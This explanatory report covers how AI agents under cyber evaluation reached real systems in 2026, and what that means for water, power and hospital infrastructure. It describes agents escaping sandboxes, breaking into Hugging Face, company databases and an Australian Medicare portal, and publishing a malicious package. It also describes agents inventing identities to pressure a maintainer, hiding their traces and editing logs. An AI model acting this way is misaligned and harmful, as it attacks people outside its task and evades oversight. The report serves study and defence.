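# Risks to power, water and hospital systems from AI agents under evaluation

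## What is a cyber evaluation, and how could one touch a power grid, a waterworks or a hospital?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI agent can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person choosing each step. The model is usually a language model like those behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the results and continue. AI companies run cyber evaluations on their own models, and specialist firms build and help run some of these. Government institutes also run their own.

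In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations outside the exercise. Electricity, water and hospital services could be affected too, because they depend on computers, some of which are connected, directly or indirectly, to the internet. How a test could reach a pump or a circuit breaker depends on how the tests and the equipment work.

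### Why developers and governments measure hacking skill

Developers want to know what a model can do before the public starts using it. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explained that it needs a detailed picture of a model's abilities to design safeguards that fit them. AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it tracks the pace of progress so that governments can prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses on defence. An agent that can find a security hole for a system's owner can also find one for an attacker.

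### From prompt to score

In the simplest common format, the capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The format comes from competitions between human hackers. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 such tasks from four competitions, and Anthropic began its own cyber evaluations with that collection in February 2025.

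A Cybench task has a written description of the goal, a set of starter files and a program that checks the answer. The model receives the description as its prompt and replies with some reasoning and one command. The surrounding software runs the command on an isolated machine and adds the output to the agent's memory, which the model uses to choose its next command. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns. In one task, the agent receives a copy of the target's program files to study, but the copy contains a dummy answer. The real answer is on a separate server, so the agent has to break in to get it.

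A correct flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0. This hides partial progress, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. An agent that answers four out of five correctly gets 0.8 on that separate measure. The researchers rated each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The main score depends only on the flag, so an agent that gets it by a route nobody planned also scores 1.

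A real attack has to pass through many machines, so evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", a mock company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and may read and write up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed an average of 22 steps per attempt and completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. A second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial control systems, though an agent also has to get through ordinary office systems.

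Much of this testing is automated. The toolkit for *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of ranges, has separate components for running the agent, setting up the target network and checking the result, so that researchers can give different models the same test.

A range is also an easier target than most real networks. AISI pointed out that its ranges had no active defenders and that an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A high score therefore shows that an agent can take over a small, poorly protected network once it is inside, but not how it would fare against a company with a competent security team.

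### Why the filters come off and the internet sometimes stays on

Released models usually run behind cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Evaluators often switch these off because otherwise they could not tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked the skill or that a filter had blocked it. In the tests that Anthropic described, the models ran without the filters and the usual monitoring for misuse but kept their safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful acts. Anthropic accepted that testing without the filters is safe only when the test is well contained.

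A sandbox is the closed computing environment in which an agent is supposed to stay. Some sandboxes are more closed than others. OpenAI described its own as separate from both the company's internal systems and the public internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test of July 2026, described virtual machines that kept the agents away from the rest of the institute's computers but deliberately gave them internet access. AISI allowed this because the agents needed to download tools for the task, and because a capable human attacker would have the internet, so an agent without it might look weaker than it is. In most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the model has no internet connection and is told this in the prompt.

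A test's scope is the set of systems and actions it permits. Scope is a rule, stated in a contract or a prompt or sometimes known only to the evaluator, whereas the sandbox is a set of technical barriers. An agent with permitted internet access can stay inside its sandbox and still go far out of scope if it uses the connection to attack a stranger's computer. The prompt may also leave the scope vague, as it did in the Anthropic tests that went wrong, where the models had no stated limits on where to look for the flag.

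### A small waterworks

An imaginary waterworks supplies one small town. A pump lifts water from a well to a tank on a hill, and the tank feeds the taps. The plant's control equipment follows the general layout in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST.

The office has ordinary computers for email, billing and the public website. These are information technology (IT), an organisation's office and data systems. The waterworks has only a few computers that monitor and run physical equipment, which are called operational technology (OT).

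The well has a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves, motors or breakers. A sensor in the tank sends it the water level. The PLC starts the pump when the water drops below one level and stops it when the water rises above a higher one. Engineers call these levels set points. The loop runs from day to day without human attention.

A server in the control room runs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to monitor and control a plant. It collects readings from the PLC at fixed intervals, stores them, and can send the PLC new set points. Staff see and change the process through the operator screen, or human-machine interface. They seldom look into the tank itself, so they have little reason to doubt a false level on the screen.

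Nobody works nights at a plant this size, so the operator on call, or a contractor who maintains the controls, has a remote login for checking faults from home. Stouffer and colleagues note that remote access for diagnosis and repair is common at field sites, and that corporate networks often connect to control centres. Older OT had neither kind of connection. It ran on specialised hardware, and much of its protection came from its isolation.

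The last part is the safety system, separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically have elaborate ones. A small waterworks might have only a float switch that cuts power to the pump before the tank overflows. If that switch has no network connection, no agent can reach it. But some modern safety systems exchange data with the control system, so their independence needs checking at each site. If all the computers fail, somebody can drive to the well and work the pump by hand. This is an example of manual fallback, which means running a service by hand or on paper when staff cannot trust its computers.

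Office computers last perhaps three to five years, and an administrator can restart one at short notice. Operational technology often stays in place for 10 to 15 years or longer. Its owners may have to plan an outage weeks ahead, and they cannot install a security update until they and the manufacturer have tested it. Some older devices lack even password protection, so an agent that reached one could compromise it with very ordinary methods. The agent could also cause trouble unintentionally, because these devices may have little spare computing capacity, and a delay too short to notice in an office can disturb a physical process.

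A substation and a hospital have recognisable counterparts to most of these parts.

| Part | Waterworks | Substation | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | Email, billing, website | The power company's office network | Patient records, appointments, test results |
| Central control | SCADA server | The power company's SCADA server | Building automation server |
| Operator screen | Tank level, pump status | Breaker positions, power flows | Temperatures, airflow, alarms |
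| Field controller | PLC at the well | PLC or similar remote unit | Building controller |
| Moving parts | Pump, valves | Circuit breakers | Fans, air vents, door locks |
| Protection | Float switch | Protective relay | Fire safety system |

A protective relay opens a breaker when it senses an electrical fault. It can act on its own programming without waiting for the control centre but, unlike the float switch, it may also have a data link to the control server. The comparison is loosest for the hospital. Building automation is clearly OT, and ventilation is important in an operating theatre, but clinicians depend just as directly on IT. A nurse who cannot open a patient's record cannot check the dose, even if the OT is unaffected. Bedside devices such as infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a programmed rate, do not fit neatly into either IT or OT.

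### Three ways a test can meet real infrastructure

An agent can get out of an exercise because the boundary is open or because the agent breaks it. AISI opened its boundary deliberately. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular left one open through a misunderstanding, although the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. At OpenAI, models got past the controls meant to keep them offline. Once an agent is on the open internet, it can in principle exchange data with anything else there, including a utility's login page or a controller that its owner has put online. An agent can also affect systems it did not target, because software it publishes as part of its attack can end up on the machines of people outside the exercise, as happened in one of the cases that Anthropic disclosed.

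An agent can also attack a real system because it mistakes it for the fictional target. In another Anthropic case, the fictional company that an agent had to attack shared its name with a real website's address, and the agent went after the real company. Designers deliberately make cyber ranges lifelike, so an agent can't tell from a target's realism that it has left the simulation. An exercise built around an invented town water company could go wrong in the same way if the agent had an open path to a real one. A rule against attacking outsiders would give weak protection, because an agent that mistook the real plant for the fictional one wouldn't realize that the rule applied.

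Finally, people may connect an agent to real equipment because that is what they want to test. The consultancy Booz Allen did this in an isolated laboratory, with real industrial controllers and a requirement that a human approve any physical action, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). No town depended on those controllers, so a test on equipment in service would be much more serious, even if the owner invited it.

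### The website and the valve

A headline about an AI agent hacking a water company could mean that the agent changed the opening hours on the company's website or that it drained the town's tank. The website may sit on a hosting firm's server with no link to the pump. To control a valve from the office network, an agent would typically need a path to the SCADA server, an account with permission to send commands, and a PLC that accepts them. Even then, the float switch or the operator might still prevent harm. But if a contractor has connected the PLC directly to the internet, the pump may be easier to reach than the billing records.

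An agent's reach is whether it can exchange data with a system, and its control is what it can then make the system do. For example, an agent that can read a tank's level but cannot change a set point has reach but almost no control.

The source of a claim matters just as much. Some claims are about what agents have done during tests that went wrong, some are about what agents have done in laboratories or for human attackers, and others are inferences from how the equipment works. An agent that can take over a laboratory controller may still be unable to get into a working plant, and one that has broken into a real company's database may be unable to run a pump.

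## What have AI agents under test reached so far?

By early December 2026, AI agents under test had got into the live systems of several companies and into an Australian government server that held health statistics. None of the published accounts discussed here describes an agent operating a pump, a circuit breaker or a medical device.

In some cases, the agent was told to break into a computer as part of a cyber evaluation and broke into the wrong one. In others, including the ones closest to health care, the agent had an ordinary research task, looking up figures on the web, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Precautions that a developer takes only for hacking tests would not have covered those agents.

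### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to the research firm Forrester, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, with reduced refusals of hacking requests. The agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service.

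Forrester says the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their exercise and went to get them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise scored them, with stealing the answers a lesser aim. METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In both accounts, the agents chose the target themselves because they expected it to help with their task. A utility would seldom help in that way unless the exercise was about utilities.

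Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and said so publicly the next day.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude broke into the systems of a real organisation. All six were capture-the-flag tasks involving the test environment of Anthropic's partner Irregular, where the internet connection was open by mistake.

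Four of the six runs affected the same company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because it expected the fictional company's computers to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not known existed. It was a scanner that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the security company's credentials to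 a place where Claude could collect them, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In the remaining run, an internal research model also could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application. Anthropic said basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, had been enough in all three incidents.

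Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents, and on 27 July it sent notices to the organisations. The earliest incident dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about twelve weeks or more. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

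That account leaves the sectors mostly unknown. Anthropic did not name the three organisations and said what kind of business only one of them, the security company, was in. It also did not identify who owned the other 14 systems that ran the package, though automated scanners made at least some of the installations.

### The AISI test with open internet access

In the same week, agents at AISI were attacking outsiders through an internet connection the institute had deliberately given them. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges and did 122 runs on them with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that went beyond what the test permitted and affected or targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

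In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

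AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The activity had continued for up to three days because the monitoring was for general security and had not been built to watch the evaluation. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before it published its report, and contacted other affected parties.

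The institute found no resulting harm, although a few actions had a limited effect outside the test. It credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, but said that in several cases the agent had nearly succeeded and human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped it.

AISI's rate of ten runs in 122, about one in twelve, is far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a very large and varied set of evaluations, while AISI also counted attempts and used a single hard challenge. Some AISI runs also influenced others through the accounts that agents left behind. The models within the AISI test are easier to compare, with unpermitted actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

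### Did the agents know that their targets were real?

Anthropic explains its three incidents by saying that the models took whatever they found to be part of a simulation, because the prompt had described the environment as one. The evidence is the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, and it differs between the three incidents.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually concluded that the company it was attacking was real but continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that because the company was real, it must be part of the exercise.

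Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that if it were on the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was not on the real internet. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took a system date in 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. When outside scanners started to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. It had needed an email account to publish the package, and at one point it tried to get money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thought that a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that the exercise was over.

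The internal research model also assumed for most of its run that the computers it scanned were simulated. Later it noticed that a computer it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without being prompted.

This was the newest of the three models, and Anthropic saw a possible sign that more advanced models respond better, but warned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. Even this model had compromised a company's application before it stopped, and Anthropic accepted that the model had gone too far.

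The agents in the AISI case had permission to use the internet, so a false belief about the internet connection cannot explain what they did. AISI found another error in its set-up. In some runs, the prompt wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted task. That belief gave agents some reason to look elsewhere, but some agents behaved the same way in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

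AISI called the evidence on what the agents believed mixed, and could not say when, if ever, they understood that their actions were real. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent that knew it was dealing with real people might do this, but so might one that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

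### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the server behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where researchers could look up totals for Australian health spending and drug subsidies. The government agency Services Australia ran the website and also runs Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry the breach happened while it was evaluating an unreleased model. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines, so this was not a cyber evaluation. According to documents that the government later gave to parliament, described in detail in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public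 model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and then turned to the Medicare portal.

According to OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

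The agent therefore went beyond the public pages it had been sent to read and accessed non-public files. The test file shows that it could also write to the server. But the portal was separate from the systems that handle patients' claims. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that the Medicare system itself had "not been in any way compromised". None of the reports mentions a system that doctors or nurses use to treat patients.

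It also seems unlikely that the agent mistook the site for part of a simulation, because it was looking for real statistics on the real web. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and that the agent had found a way around the refusals.

The dates, in Australian eastern time, show how slowly the news travelled:

- **19 June:** The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 am. It was still 18 June in the United States, and several news reports give that date.
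- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the flaw, rates the incident as low impact and takes the portal offline.
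- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.
- **22 September:** OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing.
- **24 September:** Albanese makes the breach public after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- **6 October:** Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

The agency heard of the breach 83 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said that even after the email, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026).

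Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre had not noticed the breach. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated". The portal was an old system, and the agent did not need exceptional skill to get into it. This is more worrying than the statistics themselves, because old and lightly protected computers are also common in operational technology.

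Accounts of the other Australian websites are less consistent. In September Marles said that the agent's dealings with three more sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and the Victorian Department of Health, appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. Documents tabled later describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute, so those dealings may not have been entirely normal. By the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* mentions another hack, of a New South Wales government system, which OpenAI reported within 48 hours. Kwon credited the faster warning to new real-time monitoring.

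### The CDC, the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency

The Medicare case led Asymmetric Security, a small forensics company, to look for similar activity elsewhere. On 1 October, the company reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from 55 websites between March and 20 September. The sites included those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*).

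The reported access was less closely connected to hospitals and power stations than these names suggest. The CDC is a public health agency that publishes disease statistics. The International Energy Agency publishes energy data and advises governments, but does not run a grid. The Mayo Clinic does run hospitals, but the report concerned its website. Asymmetric said most of the data the agents collected was public, and the agents appeared to have been researching public health figures.

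Asymmetric described activity that went beyond reading, including attempts to find exposed configuration files, create accounts and pass requests through outside services. It also said that agents had got into staging environments, which are test copies of websites not normally meant for the public. The press accounts do not connect these actions to particular organisations, so they do not show that an agent broke into the CDC, the Mayo Clinic or the energy agency.

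Asymmetric also reported that agents had used temporary accounts and inboxes in ways that left little trace. It could not determine whether the agents meant to hide, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. The restrictions of the exercise might have led them to use these accounts and inboxes anyway. However, OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models sometimes tried and failed to erase or change their own activity logs in internal tests.

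The report is best treated as provisional because Asymmetric had started its investigation only days earlier and relied entirely on public data, and no outside expert had confirmed its findings when Smalley wrote. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, and that its models often use government websites as authoritative sources. The CDC, the Mayo Clinic and the energy agency did not respond to requests for comment, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*.

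There is a second account for one organisation on the list, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC said that the agents had not accessed any private information. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had read public information on two SEC websites and US Census Bureau data. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, OpenAI had found no use of SEC credentials, no changes to the agency's systems and no sign of a compromise. If the other 54 entries resemble this one, the list contains a good deal of ordinary browsing. But the Medicare breach also began as a search for statistics, so a research task does not guarantee that an agent stayed on public pages.

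Other findings about OpenAI's agents add to the number of affected sites but don't show the agents getting any closer to physical equipment. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a smaller count in early September. OpenAI also admitted that its agents had turned wikis, which are websites that anybody can edit, into message boards. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026) connects the admission to a German site that a swarm of agents had taken over earlier in the year.

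### Why the absence of an industrial case is weak evidence

In the accounts above, which draw on the record published up to the end of November 2026, no agent under test controlled power, water or clinical equipment. The record includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and these cases suggest that many could go unnoticed or undisclosed.

Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic reached did not know that an agent had been in their systems until a developer searched its own records and told them. Those searches are not complete. In October OpenAI was still reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025. It had about 50 petabytes of data to review, and its own AI models were doing much of the reading. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which an agent did something its users had not intended. Most of their names are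 not public, so outsiders cannot check how many are hospitals or utilities. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach there, but that answer covers only Anthropic's models and Australian government websites.

Disclosure also takes time. The security company Manifold keeps a list of public incidents in which an agent did harm that its operator had not intended, whether in a test or in ordinary use. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reported that the list had 59 entries by 30 October, and that the median delay between an agent's first action and disclosure of the incident was 70 days. At that pace, about half of the incidents that began in late September would still have been undisclosed at the start of December. The true delay may be longer, because the list leaves out incidents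 that nobody has disclosed yet. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

An agent could reach a water plant's equipment without anyone realizing it. Reading a tank level would not disrupt the water supply. People would notice if the water stopped, but staff could easily mistake a pump shut off by an agent for a mechanical fault, especially at a small plant that keeps few records of its network traffic. This is an inference from how such plants work, and there is no published case to confirm it.

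People can also make the opposite mistake and suspect an agent behind an ordinary failure. On 12 and 13 November 2026, separate outages hit Microsoft's workplace services and the US air traffic control network. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, then passed on an unnamed expert's theory that advanced AI might be overwhelming older systems. He offered no technical evidence and was 98% certain that cyberattacks had not caused the disruptions, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). The theory concerned AI programs that write and repair their own code, not an agent that had left a test.

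Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect and said neither cyber activity nor AI agents had played a part. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, focused on a surge of data traffic in old telecommunications equipment, and its head said there was "zero evidence" of anything related to AI. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* notes that Microsoft's report was preliminary and that the aviation agency was still looking for the root cause. The findings could change, but for now these outages do not belong among the cases below.

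| Case | Agent's task | Affected sector | Furthest access reported | Who noticed first | When the affected party learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Cyber evaluation | Technology | Production systems | Hugging Face | Before OpenAI did; OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Cyber evaluation | Not disclosed | Credentials and a database of live data | Anthropic | Anthropic sent notice on 27 July |
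| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Cyber evaluation | Security company; other owners not disclosed | Code ran on 15 systems; further access at the security company | Anthropic | Anthropic sent notice to the company on 27 July |
| Anthropic, internal model | Cyber evaluation | Not disclosed | One company's web application | Anthropic | Anthropic sent notice on 27 July |
| AISI | Cyber evaluation | Open-source software | Malicious code submitted and refused; messages to real people | AISI for the incident as a whole; a maintainer caught the code | GitHub learned before AISI published its report |
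| Medicare statistics portal | Research | Government health statistics | Non-public files; a test file written to the server | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September |
| Asymmetric's 55 websites (unconfirmed) | Apparently research | Health, energy, finance, policing and others | Mostly public data; some staging environments | Asymmetric for the list as a whole | No full account |

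## How do reach and control decide how bad an intrusion is?

The agents in these cases got into databases, program files and ordinary servers. How serious such an intrusion is depends on what the agent can do with the computer it has reached and how long people can manage without whatever it disrupts.

### A ladder of access

The six rungs below sort intrusions by what the intruder can do, using the small waterworks as the example. They were devised for this report to compare cases, and no standards body uses them. The last column gives the closest category in ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems (ICS, roughly the same as OT) that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

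| Rung | What the agent can do | Example at the waterworks | Closest MITRE category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact | Exchange data with a system | Load a login page | None among the impacts |
| 2. Reading data | Read non-public files or records | Copy the plans of the plant | Theft of operational information |
| 3. Changing IT data | Alter or delete office data | Erase the billing records | Loss of productivity and revenue |
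| 4. Seeing the process | Read live values from OT | Read the tank level | Theft of operational information |
| 5. Commanding the process | Change what the equipment does | Stop the pump | Manipulation of control |
| 6. Commanding it unchecked | Do the same while screens mislead staff or the safety system is disabled | Overfill the tank while the screen shows a normal level | Manipulation of control, together with manipulation of view, loss of protection or loss of safety |

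The agent in the Medicare portal was on the second rung, and its test file brought it close to the third. None of the published accounts describes an agent under test on the fourth rung or higher.

MITRE's categories match the ladder only loosely, because most of them describe what the staff lose rather than what the intruder gains. In a loss of view, for example, staff can no longer see the state of the plant and have to go to the equipment to restart it or run it by hand. An agent could cause this by disabling the computers behind the operator screens, without ever seeing the process. The pumps may keep running as before, according to MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020).

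Loss of control means staff cannot issue commands even after the interference has stopped. During attacks on American water systems in July 2026, intruders changed the passwords on PLCs and locked the operators out, according to CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency. Manipulation of control, such as changing a set point, usually takes more knowledge of the plant, because the intruder has to know what each value does.

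### What lies between the rungs

An exposed controller responds to anyone who contacts it over the internet, so an agent can reach it without breaking in. Censys (2026), a company that continually scans the internet, counted about 134,000 hosts (devices that answer at an internet address) with industrial control services in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. About 70% of these hosts were on consumer and mobile networks. According to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet*, such devices are often in pump houses, substations and other remote sites where a cellular modem may be the only practical connection. Their registration records tend to name the phone company rather than the utility, so a researcher who finds an exposed device may have no way to warn its owner.

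More than 80% of the exposed hosts also run an ordinary IT service such as a web page, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). An agent that has practised only on office systems may therefore already be able to approach these hosts.

Owners can end this kind of exposure quickly. In October 2026, somebody attacked refrigeration equipment at hundreds of French supermarkets. Within three days, the number of exposed control panels of one affected type in France fell from 1,825 to 537, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France*. Most owners seem to have disconnected the panels without installing the missing security updates.

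In November 2023, attackers got into a controller that still had its factory password at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. With a factory password, an intruder who reaches a controller can start giving it commands in a single step, without ever touching the office network. Hammer, who collects official records of such attacks in a newsletter essay, cites a joint US advisory that lists at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. Claroty's *New Research Finds Cybercriminals are Increasingly Targeting Global Critical Infrastructure* (2026) covers more than 200 attacks on exposed equipment, and in 66% of them the attackers compromised an operator screen or a SCADA system. Claroty sells protection for such equipment, so it has an interest in the result, but its remark that many of the methods were simple fits the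 Aliquippa case.

A stolen contractor's login can give access that is just as direct, because contractors need to see and change the process to do their work. The utility may not know the connection exists. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, written for the security company Flare, Cheek (2026) studied exposed controllers of one make. He judged, with moderate confidence, that outside installers had put in a substantial share of them and that the owners' inventories did not list them.

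Larger organisations divide their networks into zones. The usual scheme is the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from the machinery upwards:

- Level 0: the pump and the sensors
- Level 1: the PLC
- Level 2: the SCADA server and operator screens
- Level 3: systems that manage the whole site
- Levels 4 and 5: the office and corporate networks

A firewall between levels 3 and 4, often with a buffer zone, lets through only the connections on an approved list. An agent that starts in the office network has to cross that boundary and then move down through the lower levels. ATT&CK for ICS concentrates on levels 0 to 2 (*Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, 2025), so it mainly covers what happens after an intruder has crossed the boundary.

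More than 70% of OT attacks began in IT, according to a report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory cited in Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). In the 27 incidents the report analysed, the preparatory phase lasted 185 days on average. That gives defenders a long time to notice, although an AI agent might need much less time than human attackers. Zones do not help if somebody has fitted a cellular modem to the PLC, because the modem connects level 1 straight to the internet.

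Some plants add a one-way gateway, whose hardware can send data from the plant to the office but not back. It may have a light source on the plant side and only a light sensor on the office side. The office can display the tank level, but an agent there can get no higher than the fourth rung through the gateway. Another connection, such as the contractor's login, could still let the agent send commands.

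Some switches can also be turned only by a person on site. A pump often has one on its own panel with a manual setting, in which the PLC no longer controls the pump. Many PLCs have a mode switch too. The Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* repeats federal advice to keep PLCs in run mode to prevent remote modification. Run mode protects the controller's program, but many controllers still accept a new set point in that mode, so an intruder might be able to overfill the tank.

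### Triton and the top rung

Human attackers have already misled staff by altering the data on operator screens and SCADA systems. They did this in a campaign against American government facilities, water systems and energy organisations, according to GovWhitePapers' summary of an advisory from the FBI, CISA and other agencies. Disabling a safety system is harder, and the best-known attempt was in 2017.

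In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, later named Triton, could rewrite the programs of the system's controllers. While they were trying to do this, some controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. FireEye, a security firm that investigated, thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while working towards the ability to do physical damage.

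The safety controllers at such a plant are different devices from the ordinary controllers and have their own programming software. To compromise them, the attackers needed malware written for that particular model, and full control of the ordinary controllers would not have been enough.

Disabling the safety system would not have caused an explosion on its own either, because the plant would have run normally until something else went wrong. The attackers would also have had to push the process past its limits or wait for an accident. MITRE's catalogue likewise has separate columns for attacks that inhibit a plant's response to danger and attacks that impair the process.

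The safety controllers had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed it.

Safety equipment is normally designed to leave a plant in a safe state when it fails, so an agent that tampered with it clumsily would most likely shut the plant down. This is inferred from the design, and the Triton attack is one case that supports it. A shutdown at a chemical works mainly costs money, but one at a power station can itself do harm by cutting off electricity.

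### Time before harm, time to recover

Intruders with the same level of reach and control can do very different amounts of damage, because some processes fail faster than others and some take longer to restore. Opening a circuit breaker can cut off power at once, while stopping a well pump doesn't cut off water until the storage tank is empty.

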